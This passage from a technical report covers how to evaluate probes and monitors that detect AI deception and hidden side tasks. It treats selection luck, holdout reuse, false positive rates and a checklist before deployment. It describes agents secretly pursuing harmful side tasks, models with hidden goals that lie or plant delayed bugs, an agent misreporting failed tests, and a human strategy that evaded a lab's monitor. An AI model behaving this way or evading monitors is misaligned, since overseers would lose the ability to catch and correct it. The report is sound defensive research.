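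Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The probe's AUROCs were high and did not reveal the problem.

### Probes in a working product

Google uses probes to catch people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. This is misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by the model, but it tests whether a probe can survive real traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One cause is averaging. A simple probe scores a prompt of n tokens as

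score = (1/n) × Σ w · x_j

where x_j holds the activations at token j. If only 20 tokens of a 20,000-token prompt concern an attack, the average dilutes their contribution a thousandfold. A more elaborate probe that learns which tokens to weight raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues had more success with a design that applies several learned directions to every token, takes the highest score for each direction, and adds up those maxima. It improved results on long prompts without any long prompts in its training data.

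One study tested its probes only on data that differed from the training and validation data, which is a harder test than most published probes face. The best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where a probe was unsure, although the margins of error are wide. The new probe designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

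Kramár and colleagues also give an example of selection that works. Training the same probe from different random starting points produces noticeably different results. They trained many copies and kept those with the best validation scores. These also did better on the test data, which had not been used to choose them.

### Telling FIBS

*Telling FIBS* reports the most encouraging results for deception probes. It uses 163,016 transcripts assembled in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false. Most transcripts consist of an existing conversation, a question such as whether the last answer was accurate, and a true or false reply. The researchers trained four types of probe, ranging from linear probes to a small neural network that combines many tokens and layers.

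The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of computer tasks for AI agents. Every agent had an ordinary job, and some were also secretly told to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, the researchers added a question about the agent's conduct, scored the activations once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes", and subtracted one score from the other. For comparison, language models acting as text monitors judged the agent's actions without seeing its private reasoning.

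With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe's AUROC was 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, against 97.7% for the best text monitor. On BashArena it was 98.0% against 97.6%. The difference was much larger on the same BashArena steps at a false positive rate of 1%, where the probe caught 73% of the steps taken after the side task began and the text monitor caught 35%. More training data helped throughout, with no sign of levelling off at about 153,000 transcripts. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, by contrast, a mixture of all three kinds of lie was never the best training set, but that study used only 1,000 examples.

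Three details make these figures less impressive. First, the researchers set every threshold on the test data, so the 1% rate is guaranteed there but might not hold elsewhere. Second, they counted a refusal by the text monitor as its highest level of suspicion, so refusals on innocent steps use up some of its 1% allowance for false alarms. Kimi K3, an open model that refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps it scored, still trailed the best probe by 25 to 28 percentage points across the two collections. Third, the best type of probe varied with the agent. The type that led on Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena caught 29% of side-task steps on another large model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, where the simple linear probes caught 46%.

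A false positive rate of 1% per step is also high for long tasks. The Qwen episodes in BashArena averaged about 66 steps. If false alarms were independent, nearly half of honest episodes of that length would trigger at least one false alarm.

### The choice of follow-up question

The researchers tried three questions on the test transcripts:

- Did the agent take any actions misaligned with the user's intent?
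- Did it do anything the user had not asked for?
- Did it take actions towards a hidden side task?

They used the question about unrequested actions for SHADE-Arena and the one about a hidden side task for BashArena, where less specific questions caused false alarms in long episodes.

The choice of question changed the probes' scores by more than the best probe's lead over the best text monitor. On BashArena with Qwen3.5-397B, asking about a hidden side task instead of unrequested actions raised the AUROC of every type of probe by 0.03 to 0.06, and the best probe led by 0.004. With the question about unrequested actions, which was used on SHADE-Arena, that probe would have scored at most 0.95, below the text monitor's 0.976. The text monitors used the same prompts in both collections, so they had no comparable choice.

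Hardly any of the 0.03 to 0.06 advantage is luck. Even if each episode counts as only one observation, the best of three equally good questions would gain only about 0.002 by chance. The winning question probably did better because it fits the test setup, in which researchers gave the misbehaving agents a hidden side task in their instructions. New BashArena episodes would show the same advantage, so testing whether it holds elsewhere would require misbehaviour that arises in some other way.

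The researchers did not always report the highest score. On SHADE-Arena, the question about a hidden side task also gave the best result for 29 of the 36 combinations of model and probe, but they reported results for the other question. With Kimi K3 as the agent in BashArena, two types of probe scored at least 0.97 with either question.

### Staged misbehaviour and models that suspect a test

An agent's secret instruction affects the activations that the probe uses, but the text monitors are not given the instruction. A probe might therefore respond to the instruction instead of the misbehaviour. *Telling FIBS* partly controls for this by counting the steps before the side task begins as normal. The instruction is already present during those steps, so a probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms on them. But the probe could still be detecting that the agent has started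 to follow a secret order, which a model acting on its own motives would not have.

The researchers therefore also tested false statements that the models had not been instructed to make. Models developed in China often repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions. On every model but the smallest, all four types of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which makes the task easier. The false and truthful answers could also come from different questions, so differences in topic may have helped the probes.

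They also tested eight models with secrets, seven trained by Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. AUROCs were between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the model that does badly at maths. These scores do not necessarily reverse Cooney and colleagues' result, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold as balanced accuracy does. The researchers also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not, which leaves out less clear cases. A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a falsehood, did about as well as the neural-network probe, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908.

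The researchers added a model that promotes a fictional company to paying customers and behaves normally with free users. When it denied this goal to paying customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 2%. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged it only 2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal while it is dealing with free users. If so, auditors have to find the circumstances in which the model does "believe" it has the goal before a lie detector can work.

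Staging causes a different problem if the model suspects a test, as Cooney and colleagues also note. If scenarios written to tempt a model into misbehaving look artificial and the normal transcripts do not, a feature that tracks the model's suspicion would separate the two groups very well. But that feature would be no use in deployment, where a misbehaving model might have no reason to suspect a test.

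SHADE-Arena and BashArena place honest and misbehaving agents in the same environments, so an artificial environment should make both equally suspicious that they are being tested. But a secret instruction to do harm could also look like part of a test. Researchers can check for this by splitting the misbehaving transcripts by whether the model's reasoning mentions a test, then comparing the detector's scores. If the scores are high only when the reasoning mentions a test, the detector has probably learned to detect suspicion of a test instead of misbehaviour. This check misses cases where the model suspects a test without writing it down.

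## What happens when a test set is used more than once

A held-out set can expose selection luck because nobody has used it to choose the detector. This is no longer true once a team acts on the test score. If a detector scores 0.71 with maximum pooling, and the team then tries mean pooling and gets 0.74, the second score comes from data that helped the team choose the pooling rule. This is called adaptive reuse because each choice depends on earlier results from the same data. It is harder to correct for than a search through a fixed list because nobody knows the candidates in advance.

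### Two hundred useless features

The calculations about detectors in this section are this report's own. Suppose a team has picked 200 features from its discovery data, all of them useless, and has a held-out set of 50 misbehaving and 50 normal transcripts.

1. The team checks each feature on the held-out set. By chance, about 100 have an AUROC above 0.5.
2. It drops the rest, which looks like a sensible precaution.
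3. It scales the remaining features to the same spread and adds them up to make one detector.
4. It tests that detector on the same held-out set.

The detector will typically score about 0.87, although its true AUROC is 0.5. The features that the team kept average only about 0.55 each, but their small advantages all point the same way on these 100 transcripts. Adding K features multiplies the advantage by K and the noise only by √K. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, then with n transcripts in each group

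expected test AUROC ≈ Φ(0.8 × √(K/n))

| Features checked | Features kept | Test AUROC, 50 per group | Test AUROC, 500 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Correcting for 200 tests does not help, because each of the 200 checks decided whether a feature went into the sum. The team therefore chose among 2²⁰⁰ possible sums, not 200 detectors. With the correction, 0.87 still looks far too high to be luck, because the best single feature out of 200 useless ones would reach only about 0.66.

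Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, ran an experiment with random labels and 10,000 random attributes, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. They kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out set but 50% of the time on new data. A similar problem arises in finance when a strategy combines several signals. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, warns that researchers usually choose the direction of each signal so that it predicts positive returns in the past data, which makes a "highly significant" backtest easy to produce.

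The trick also works without features. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits random guesses to a competition, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote. By the formula above, with n as the number of hidden labels, a vote built from 1,000 random submissions would get about 61% of 4,000 labels right.

### One final test on new scenarios

The simplest remedy is to divide the data into three:

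1. A discovery set, for searching the library.
2. A validation set, for choosing the layer, the pooling rule, the combination of features and the threshold. The team can use it as often as it likes.
3. A test set, which the team uses once, after it has fixed everything else.

If the test result leads to any change, even dropping one odd transcript, the test set has become validation data and the team needs a new test set. Splitting the data also leaves each part small. A team with 60 independent misbehaving scenarios and 60 normal ones that keeps a third for the final test would have 20 of each, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 could easily score from 0.60 to 0.90 on them.

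The team also has to keep related transcripts on the same side of the split. In the earlier example, with 20 scenarios per group and 50 transcripts from each scenario, a useless feature that depended only on the scenario could reach 0.90. If the team divides the transcripts at random, every scenario ends up on both sides and the feature scores about 0.90 again in the test. If it assigns whole scenarios to one side or the other, the feature's test score averages 0.5. Paraphrases and other near-copies of a scenario should go on the same side as the original.

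The team can also hold out a whole data source or model version, which allows the new-source and new-version tests described earlier. It should record the scenario, source and model version of every transcript before the search, since it may be tempted to redefine the groups after seeing the scores.

### Giving the team less feedback

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout for teams that need to consult their test data many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows.

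1. The analyst submits a rule, and the algorithm calculates its average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
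4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. The noise hides the effect of any single held-out example, so the analyst cannot gradually learn the quirks of the sample. With random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers correlated 20 of the attributes with the labels, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

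The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than any detector team has. For a team to ask 100 questions with a budget of 10 and a 95% chance that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth, the theorem requires about 14 million held-out examples. A fresh test set for each question would take only about 41,500 in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used less noise. But even a threshold of 0.04 is too tight for small samples. With 50 transcripts per group in each set, a useless feature's AUROCs on the two sets would differ by more than 0.04 about 60% of the time, so chance differences would soon use up the budget even without overfitting.

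Another of their algorithms gives only yes-or-no answers, which suggests a more practical rule. Someone outside the team keeps the test set and reports only whether each candidate passes a threshold fixed in advance, and the team has to stop at the first "yes". Until then every answer is "no", so the team's next candidate depends only on how many have failed. The order of candidates is therefore fixed from the start, and Bonferroni's method is enough. With 20 attempts allowed and 50 transcripts per group, the threshold would be an AUROC of about 0.66.

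Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies a similar idea to leaderboards. If a new submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. With a margin of 0.05 and a best score of 0.80, a submission that scores 0.83 changes nothing, while one that scores 0.86 appears as 0.85. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the displayed score can improve only about 20 times over the whole contest, and contestants learn little about the test set.

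If a leaderboard shows every score, its error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin, and its error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets the margin automatically, using 1,785 submissions to a real competition, and the ranking hardly changed.

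### Repeating the selection on half the data

A team that has already finished its search can still check whether its way of choosing a winner works. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a method for trading strategies. For features, it would go like this:

1. Score every candidate on every transcript, including every layer and pooling rule that the team tried.
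2. Divide the scenarios into 16 equal blocks, each with misbehaving and normal ones.
3. Take eight blocks and find the candidate with the highest AUROC.
4. See where that candidate ranks among all the candidates on the other eight blocks.
5. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. (The paper gives 12,780, apparently a misprint.)

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks below the median on the other half. PBO should be around 50% if every candidate is useless. It was 55% for the 8,800 trading rules on random prices described earlier, and fell to 13% when the researchers added a real monthly pattern to the prices. They mention 5% as a customary limit.

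For a feature library, beating the median is too easy a test, because nearly all the features may be useless. The median AUROC will then be about 0.5, and in a large sample a winner with a true AUROC of 0.55 would almost always beat it. The winners' average AUROC on the other half is more informative. Both PBO and this average describe the selection method, applied to half the data at a time, not the particular feature the team ends up with. Neither would reveal a confound present in every block. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using PBO to guide the search, since a team that adjusts its method until PBO looks good has overfitted to PBO too.

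### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

In theory, then, a heavily reused benchmark could be badly misleading. Two studies from 2019 found much less damage than this would suggest.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of images that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The models with the highest original scores tended to lose less. If reuse had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most test results to learn from. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they almost exactly recovered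 the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of the new images. In the terms used earlier, the fall came mostly from a change of population, not from selection luck.

The other study avoids that complication. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, randomly divides each test set into a public part, which provides scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting, even with up to 35,000 submissions. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points in either direction. The exceptions had very small test sets or faulty splits. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

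Blum and Hardt offer the explanation that researchers are in effect following the Ladder's rule if they pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. They picked the best of 30 training settings, once using a validation set and once using the test set. Using the test set raised the reported accuracy on all five benchmarks, but only by a little compared with other sources of variation, such as how the data were split. Tuning all the models on the test set barely changed their ranking. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined similar searches and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of them.

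### Large test sets with few positives

These results are reassuring for benchmarks with thousands of examples of each kind, where most candidates are good models that differ by more than the noise. A search for misbehaviour has fewer examples, and nearly all of its candidates may be useless. Fregonara and colleagues compared 30 plausible settings at a time, while a feature library contains 65,536 candidates.

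The small number of misbehaving transcripts is the bigger problem. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against the effects of reuse. With 5,000 misbehaving and 5,000 normal transcripts, a sum of 100 useless features chosen as in the earlier example would reach an AUROC of only 0.54. With 20 misbehaving and 10,000 normal transcripts, it would reach about 0.90, even though this test set is slightly larger. Related examples caused the same problem in the brain-recording competition, so the relevant sample size is the number of independent misbehaving scenarios.

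### When a whole field shares a few benchmarks

The 200 features in the first example could come from many teams. Suppose 20 teams each check ten features on the same public deception benchmark and publish the ones that score above 0.5. A later team combines the 100 published features and tests the result once on that benchmark. It will report an AUROC of about 0.87 for a useless detector, even though it followed every rule. The same can happen with pooling rules, training instructions or follow-up questions like those in *Telling FIBS*, if researchers choose them by their scores on a shared benchmark and others then adopt them.

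The Ladder gives less protection when teams read one another's results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one contestant holds several accounts, the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that share results are in much the same position as that contestant.

Deception benchmarks also tend to consist of several datasets with separate scores, so a submission can be the best in more ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. They submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. In some trials they saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record, as with the Ladder. The combined rule then came first on the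 reused data but not on held-out data 49% of the time, averaged over the four benchmarks. In other trials they saw a submission's separate task scores unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task, and the figure rose to 95%. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary research.

Public benchmarks can also leak into training data, which is a separate problem from reuse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base language models can reproduce complete test questions and answers from public benchmarks. A model that has memorised a deception benchmark may process the benchmark's transcripts differently from text it has never seen, so a detector's score on the benchmark may not predict its performance on new text.

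Keeping part of a benchmark private, as Kaggle does, would help with both problems. The maintainers would run each detector on the private scenarios and publish one score for it. A Kaggle competition ends when the private scores come out, but researchers would use these scores to design the next detector, so the maintainers would need new private scenarios for each round.

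## The evidence a detector should have before it is deployed

How good a detector has to be depends on what people will do with its alarms. A team might use one to guide further research, send transcripts to a human reviewer, block a model's actions automatically, or support a claim that a model is safe. Mistakes generally become more serious in that order.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
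|---|---|---|
| Research lead | A few days of a researcher's time | Small, since there are other leads |
| Flag for human review | A few minutes of reading | One incident goes unread, as it would have without the detector |
| Automatic block | A legitimate task stops before anyone has checked | The harmful action goes ahead |
| Support for a safety claim | An unnecessary investigation | People trust a dangerous model with more |

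The calculations about detectors in this section are this report's own. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, a team should act on the alarm when

p / (1 − p) > cost of acting on a false alarm / benefit of acting on a real one

If catching one incident is worth reading 1,000 transcripts, human review is worthwhile when more than about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If stopping a legitimate task does a tenth as much harm as letting a misbehaving one continue, automatic blocking is worthwhile when more than one alarm in 11, or about 9%, is real.

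The rule doesn't cover safety claims, because they rest on the absence of alarms. What matters there is how often the detector misses.

### One misbehaving transcript in 10,000

Let π be the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour, D the share of those that the detector catches, and F its false positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

If one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, a million transcripts include 100 such cases. A detector that catches 90% of them produces 90 real alarms. The number of false alarms depends on F.

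| False positive rate | False alarms per million transcripts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector is good enough for human review given the costs above, but it raises far too many false alarms for automatic blocking. Catching every case instead of 90% would only increase the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 1%.

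AUROC hides this problem. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of cases requires an AUROC of about 0.995 at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 0.9998 at a rate of 0.01%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch only about a fifth of cases at the 0.01% rate. Teams should therefore report the detection rate at the false positive rate they intend to use.

The share of misbehaving transcripts also depends on where a team looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in total, or one in 120 million.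 (These rates are rough, because one incident can span several transcripts.)

The larger search had two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them in the second. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01%, the second stage would have raised about 920 false alarms alongside the four real incidents.

### Thirty thousand normal transcripts

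A team needs many normal transcripts to show that a detector's false positive rate is as low as 0.01%. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent normal transcripts is (1 − F)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when F is about 3/n, so a team that sees no false alarms in 30,000 such transcripts can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.01%.

The same reasoning applies to misses. A detector that catches 30 of 30 misbehaving transcripts could have a true detection rate as low as 90%, since a detector with that rate would catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If it catches 29 of 30, the lower limit is 85%. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% takes about 300 misbehaving transcripts without a miss.

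These limits assume independent transcripts. If the 30,000 normal transcripts came from 300 scenarios, and all transcripts from the same scenario got the same score, zero false alarms would only show that the rate is below about 1%.

The team also needs separate normal transcripts for setting the threshold. If it puts the threshold just above the highest score among 30,000 of them, there is an even chance that a transcript in another 30,000 will score higher and cause a false alarm. If the team uses 300,000 transcripts to set the threshold instead, the chance of no false alarms in a test on 30,000 rises to about 91%.

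Transcripts from real use are the best source of normal examples, but some of them may contain misbehaviour. If one in 10,000 does, a sample of 30,000 would include about three cases, and a good detector should raise an alarm on them. Someone who doesn't know the detector's scores should judge all the transcripts that raised an alarm, mixed with others that didn't. Otherwise the team may be tempted to count false alarms as real misbehaviour.

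### When the detector stays silent

If a detector catches half of all cases and raises few false alarms, a negative result only halves the odds that a transcript contains misbehaviour. The same applies to audits of a whole model. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If an audit that would find such a goal half the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 5.3%. An audit that would find it 90% of the time would lower the chance to 1.1% if it also found nothing.

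Running the detector on more transcripts helps only if it has a new chance of catching misbehaviour in each one. If it cannot respond to a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, a million transcripts without a flag are no evidence that this kind is absent.

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an audit that failed in this way. Researchers had trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit missed this behaviour because its tests did not create those conditions. Anthropic's separate monitoring of the model's activity does detect it. Earlier audits had done better. In one, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones.

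The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar objection to a later report, whose case rests partly on the claim that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He points out that Anthropic did not notice the unintended internet access in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review of past transcripts. That review missed a group of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

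A safety claim also has to cover misbehaviour designed to avoid detection. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. The monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks written by a model, but almost none that used the best strategy a person had devised. The first result is useful for planning a review queue, but the second matters more for a safety claim, unless there is good reason to think the model would not find that strategy. Anthropic offers some evidence of this kind for known gaps in the system's coverage, which its models did not mention when asked to guess its main weaknesses.

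### What the labels mean

All these calculations assume that someone can tell which transcripts contain misbehaviour. For deception this is often difficult. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the clear examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception. In strategic deception, a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

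It can be hard to tell strategy from habit. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a second system penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to summarise the other applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to fool the second system, or it might have picked up a habit that earned rewards. Researchers cannot tell which from the summaries alone, so they would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

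Role-play is another difficulty, because a model told to act as a deceiver may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a false statement may be sincere. Smith and colleagues consider several solutions, such as using the model's written reasoning to label transcripts or training models to deceive, and expect each to help but not to be sufficient.

Another option is to detect false statements instead of deceptive intent. *Telling FIBS* does this, and accepts three kinds of evidence that a model knows a statement is false:

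- The conversation contains clear evidence against the statement.
- The model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is removed.
- The model must have learned the truth in order to do well in training.

Most of its training data relies on the first kind, and the researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. This is low for training, but far too high for testing a false positive rate of 0.01%. If 0.74% of 30,000 supposedly normal transcripts contained falsehoods, a perfect detector would appear to raise 222 false alarms. People therefore have to check the alarms in a final test.

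A team should also name its detector after what the labels cover. If every positive example is a lie the model was told to tell, the test is evidence only that the detector finds instructed lies, and calling it a deception detector claims too much.

### A checklist

The following evidence covers the main problems in earlier sections.

1. A log of the search, with every library, layer, pooling rule and set of prompts that the team tried. Without it, nobody can work out how much luck could have raised the winning score.
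2. An adjusted score. The team should report a haircut score to show the strength of the evidence and a shrunken one to predict performance, because the raw score of a winner is usually too high.
3. A threshold fixed in advance. A threshold chosen on the test data guarantees the false positive rate on that data and nowhere else.
4. One test on untouched data from new sources. New scenarios expose selection luck, and new sources expose confounds and changes of population.
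5. A comparison with a plain probe and a text monitor on the same transcripts. If either does as well at the same cost, searching the library has added nothing.
6. Replication by another team, with its own scenarios and labels. This can expose coding errors, such as the threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found, as well as odd labelling decisions.
7. Scheduled re-tests, after every model update and at fixed intervals in between. A detector that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to find.
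8. A rule for retirement, written before deployment. After a bad re-test, a team that has spent months on a detector will find it easy to think of reasons for keeping it.

Denamganaï gives a theoretical reason for including a text monitor. If the transcript determines whether a claim is true, the activations cannot contain more information about that claim than the transcript. In the experiments, a language model was asked to pick the true account of a conversation from several similar false ones. It closed 92% to 100% of the gap between uninformed and perfect ranking when it read the transcript, but only 12% to 25% when it read written explanations of the activations. A detector built from internals therefore has to use less compute than a text monitor or detect something that the text does not reveal.

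A detector used only to suggest research leads needs just the first two items. One that sends transcripts to human reviewers needs everything except replication, which can follow while it runs. One that blocks outputs automatically needs all eight, with enough normal transcripts to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector used to support a safety claim needs all eight, tests against attacks by people who know how it works, and an argument that it would respond to kinds of misbehaviour nobody has tested.

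### One feature from search to retirement

Suppose a team wants to catch a coding agent that tells users its tests passed when they failed. The results in this example are invented, but the adjustments use the formulas from earlier sections.

The team writes 60 scenarios in which the agent misreports its results and 60 in which it reports them honestly, and takes one transcript from each. It searches 65,536 features at each of three layers with two pooling rules, for a total of 393,216 logged candidates. The best feature has an AUROC of 0.97.

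The best of that many useless features would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.75, so luck is not a plausible explanation for 0.97. The haircut lowers the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.89. If genuine features vary as much as in the earlier shrinkage example, the estimated true AUROC is about 0.92. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a feature with that AUROC would catch just under half of the misreports at a false positive rate of 2%.

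This is too weak for blocking, but it might be enough to choose transcripts for a more expensive monitor. The team finds and records the threshold that 2% of 10,000 ordinary transcripts exceed.

For the final test, a different group of people writes 100 scenarios with misreporting, some in programming languages absent from the first set. The team adds 30,000 transcripts from ordinary use. The feature detects 52 of the 100 misreports, which is compatible with a true rate of 42% to 62%, and flags 2.3% of the ordinary transcripts.

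A plain probe that flags the same share catches 54 of the 100, so the test does not show that either is better. The team keeps the feature only because it already runs the library on every transcript. A text monitor catches 90 because the failed tests appear in the transcript, but it costs too much to run on every transcript.

The team therefore runs the text monitor only on transcripts that the feature flags. Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 misreports. The feature passes on about 23,000 transcripts, including 52 of the misreports. If the text monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, the reviewers receive 47 real cases and 115 false alarms, so 29% of the alarms are real. That would be more than enough for human review. The feature alone would have given them one real case in every 440 or so alarms. (The calculation assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes.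 If the same odd transcripts confuse both, there will be more false alarms.)

While the system runs, a second team tests the feature on its own set of 50 misreports and catches 22, which is consistent with the first result. The second team also finds four transcripts in the original data in which the agent seems to have misread the test output rather than misreported it. The first team removes these transcripts and repeats the search, which selects the same feature.

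The team re-tests the feature on 50 new misreports every three months and after each model update. They will retire the feature if it catches fewer than 15 of the misreports or flags more than 5% of ordinary transcripts. A feature that still catches half of all misreports would catch fewer than 15 in only about one re-test in 800, while a feature that catches only 20% would do so in about 94% of re-tests.

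After the second update, the feature catches 11 of 50. The team retires it and runs the text monitor on a sample of the transcripts the feature had not flagged since its last successful re-test.

### What laboratories and evaluators publish

Laboratories now publish a lot about their monitoring, but most of the detailed figures are for text monitors. Anthropic's Mythos Preview risk report gives results for two monitors based on Claude Opus 4.6. One of them, which reads only the model's output, including its reasoning, flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations selected for stealth, 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning, and 1.2% of real internal traffic. If one output in 10,000 were misaligned and the monitor caught 96% of the misaligned outputs, about 0.8% of its flags would be correct. Further automatic filters narrow down the flags, and researchers read around 50 cases a week.

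Some of the results are from very small samples. The last column of the table gives the lowest detection rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes the cases were random samples, which they were not.

| Test | Caught | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately misaligned models | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Staged attacks by Anthropic staff | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless or risky behaviour | 5 of 7 | 34% |
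| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 72% |

The first row is for the monitor that reads only outputs, and the others are for a later version of the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs. Anthropic also tested the second monitor on long transcripts. With 400,000 tokens of harmless text added, it caught 87% of the cases in an internal test set.

These results do well on the checklist's items for variety of sources, outside attacks and candour about failures. Anthropic also reports how much traffic each monitor covers, which matters because a monitor that catches 90% of the cases it reads, but reads only 5% of all cases, catches 4.5% overall. But the results include no comparison with a probe, and they omit the number of examples behind several percentages.

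OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, two more automated stages and a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats such monitoring as one of three sources of evidence, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

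A detector is only one part of the argument for a safety claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. If the first claim is true, a weak monitor may be enough for now, but it will become less adequate as models improve.

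An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports such an argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's earlier argument, from February, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A conclusion may well be right even when the published evidence for it is weak, so a reviewer who judges the conclusion and the evidence separately is more useful than one who only approves or rejects.

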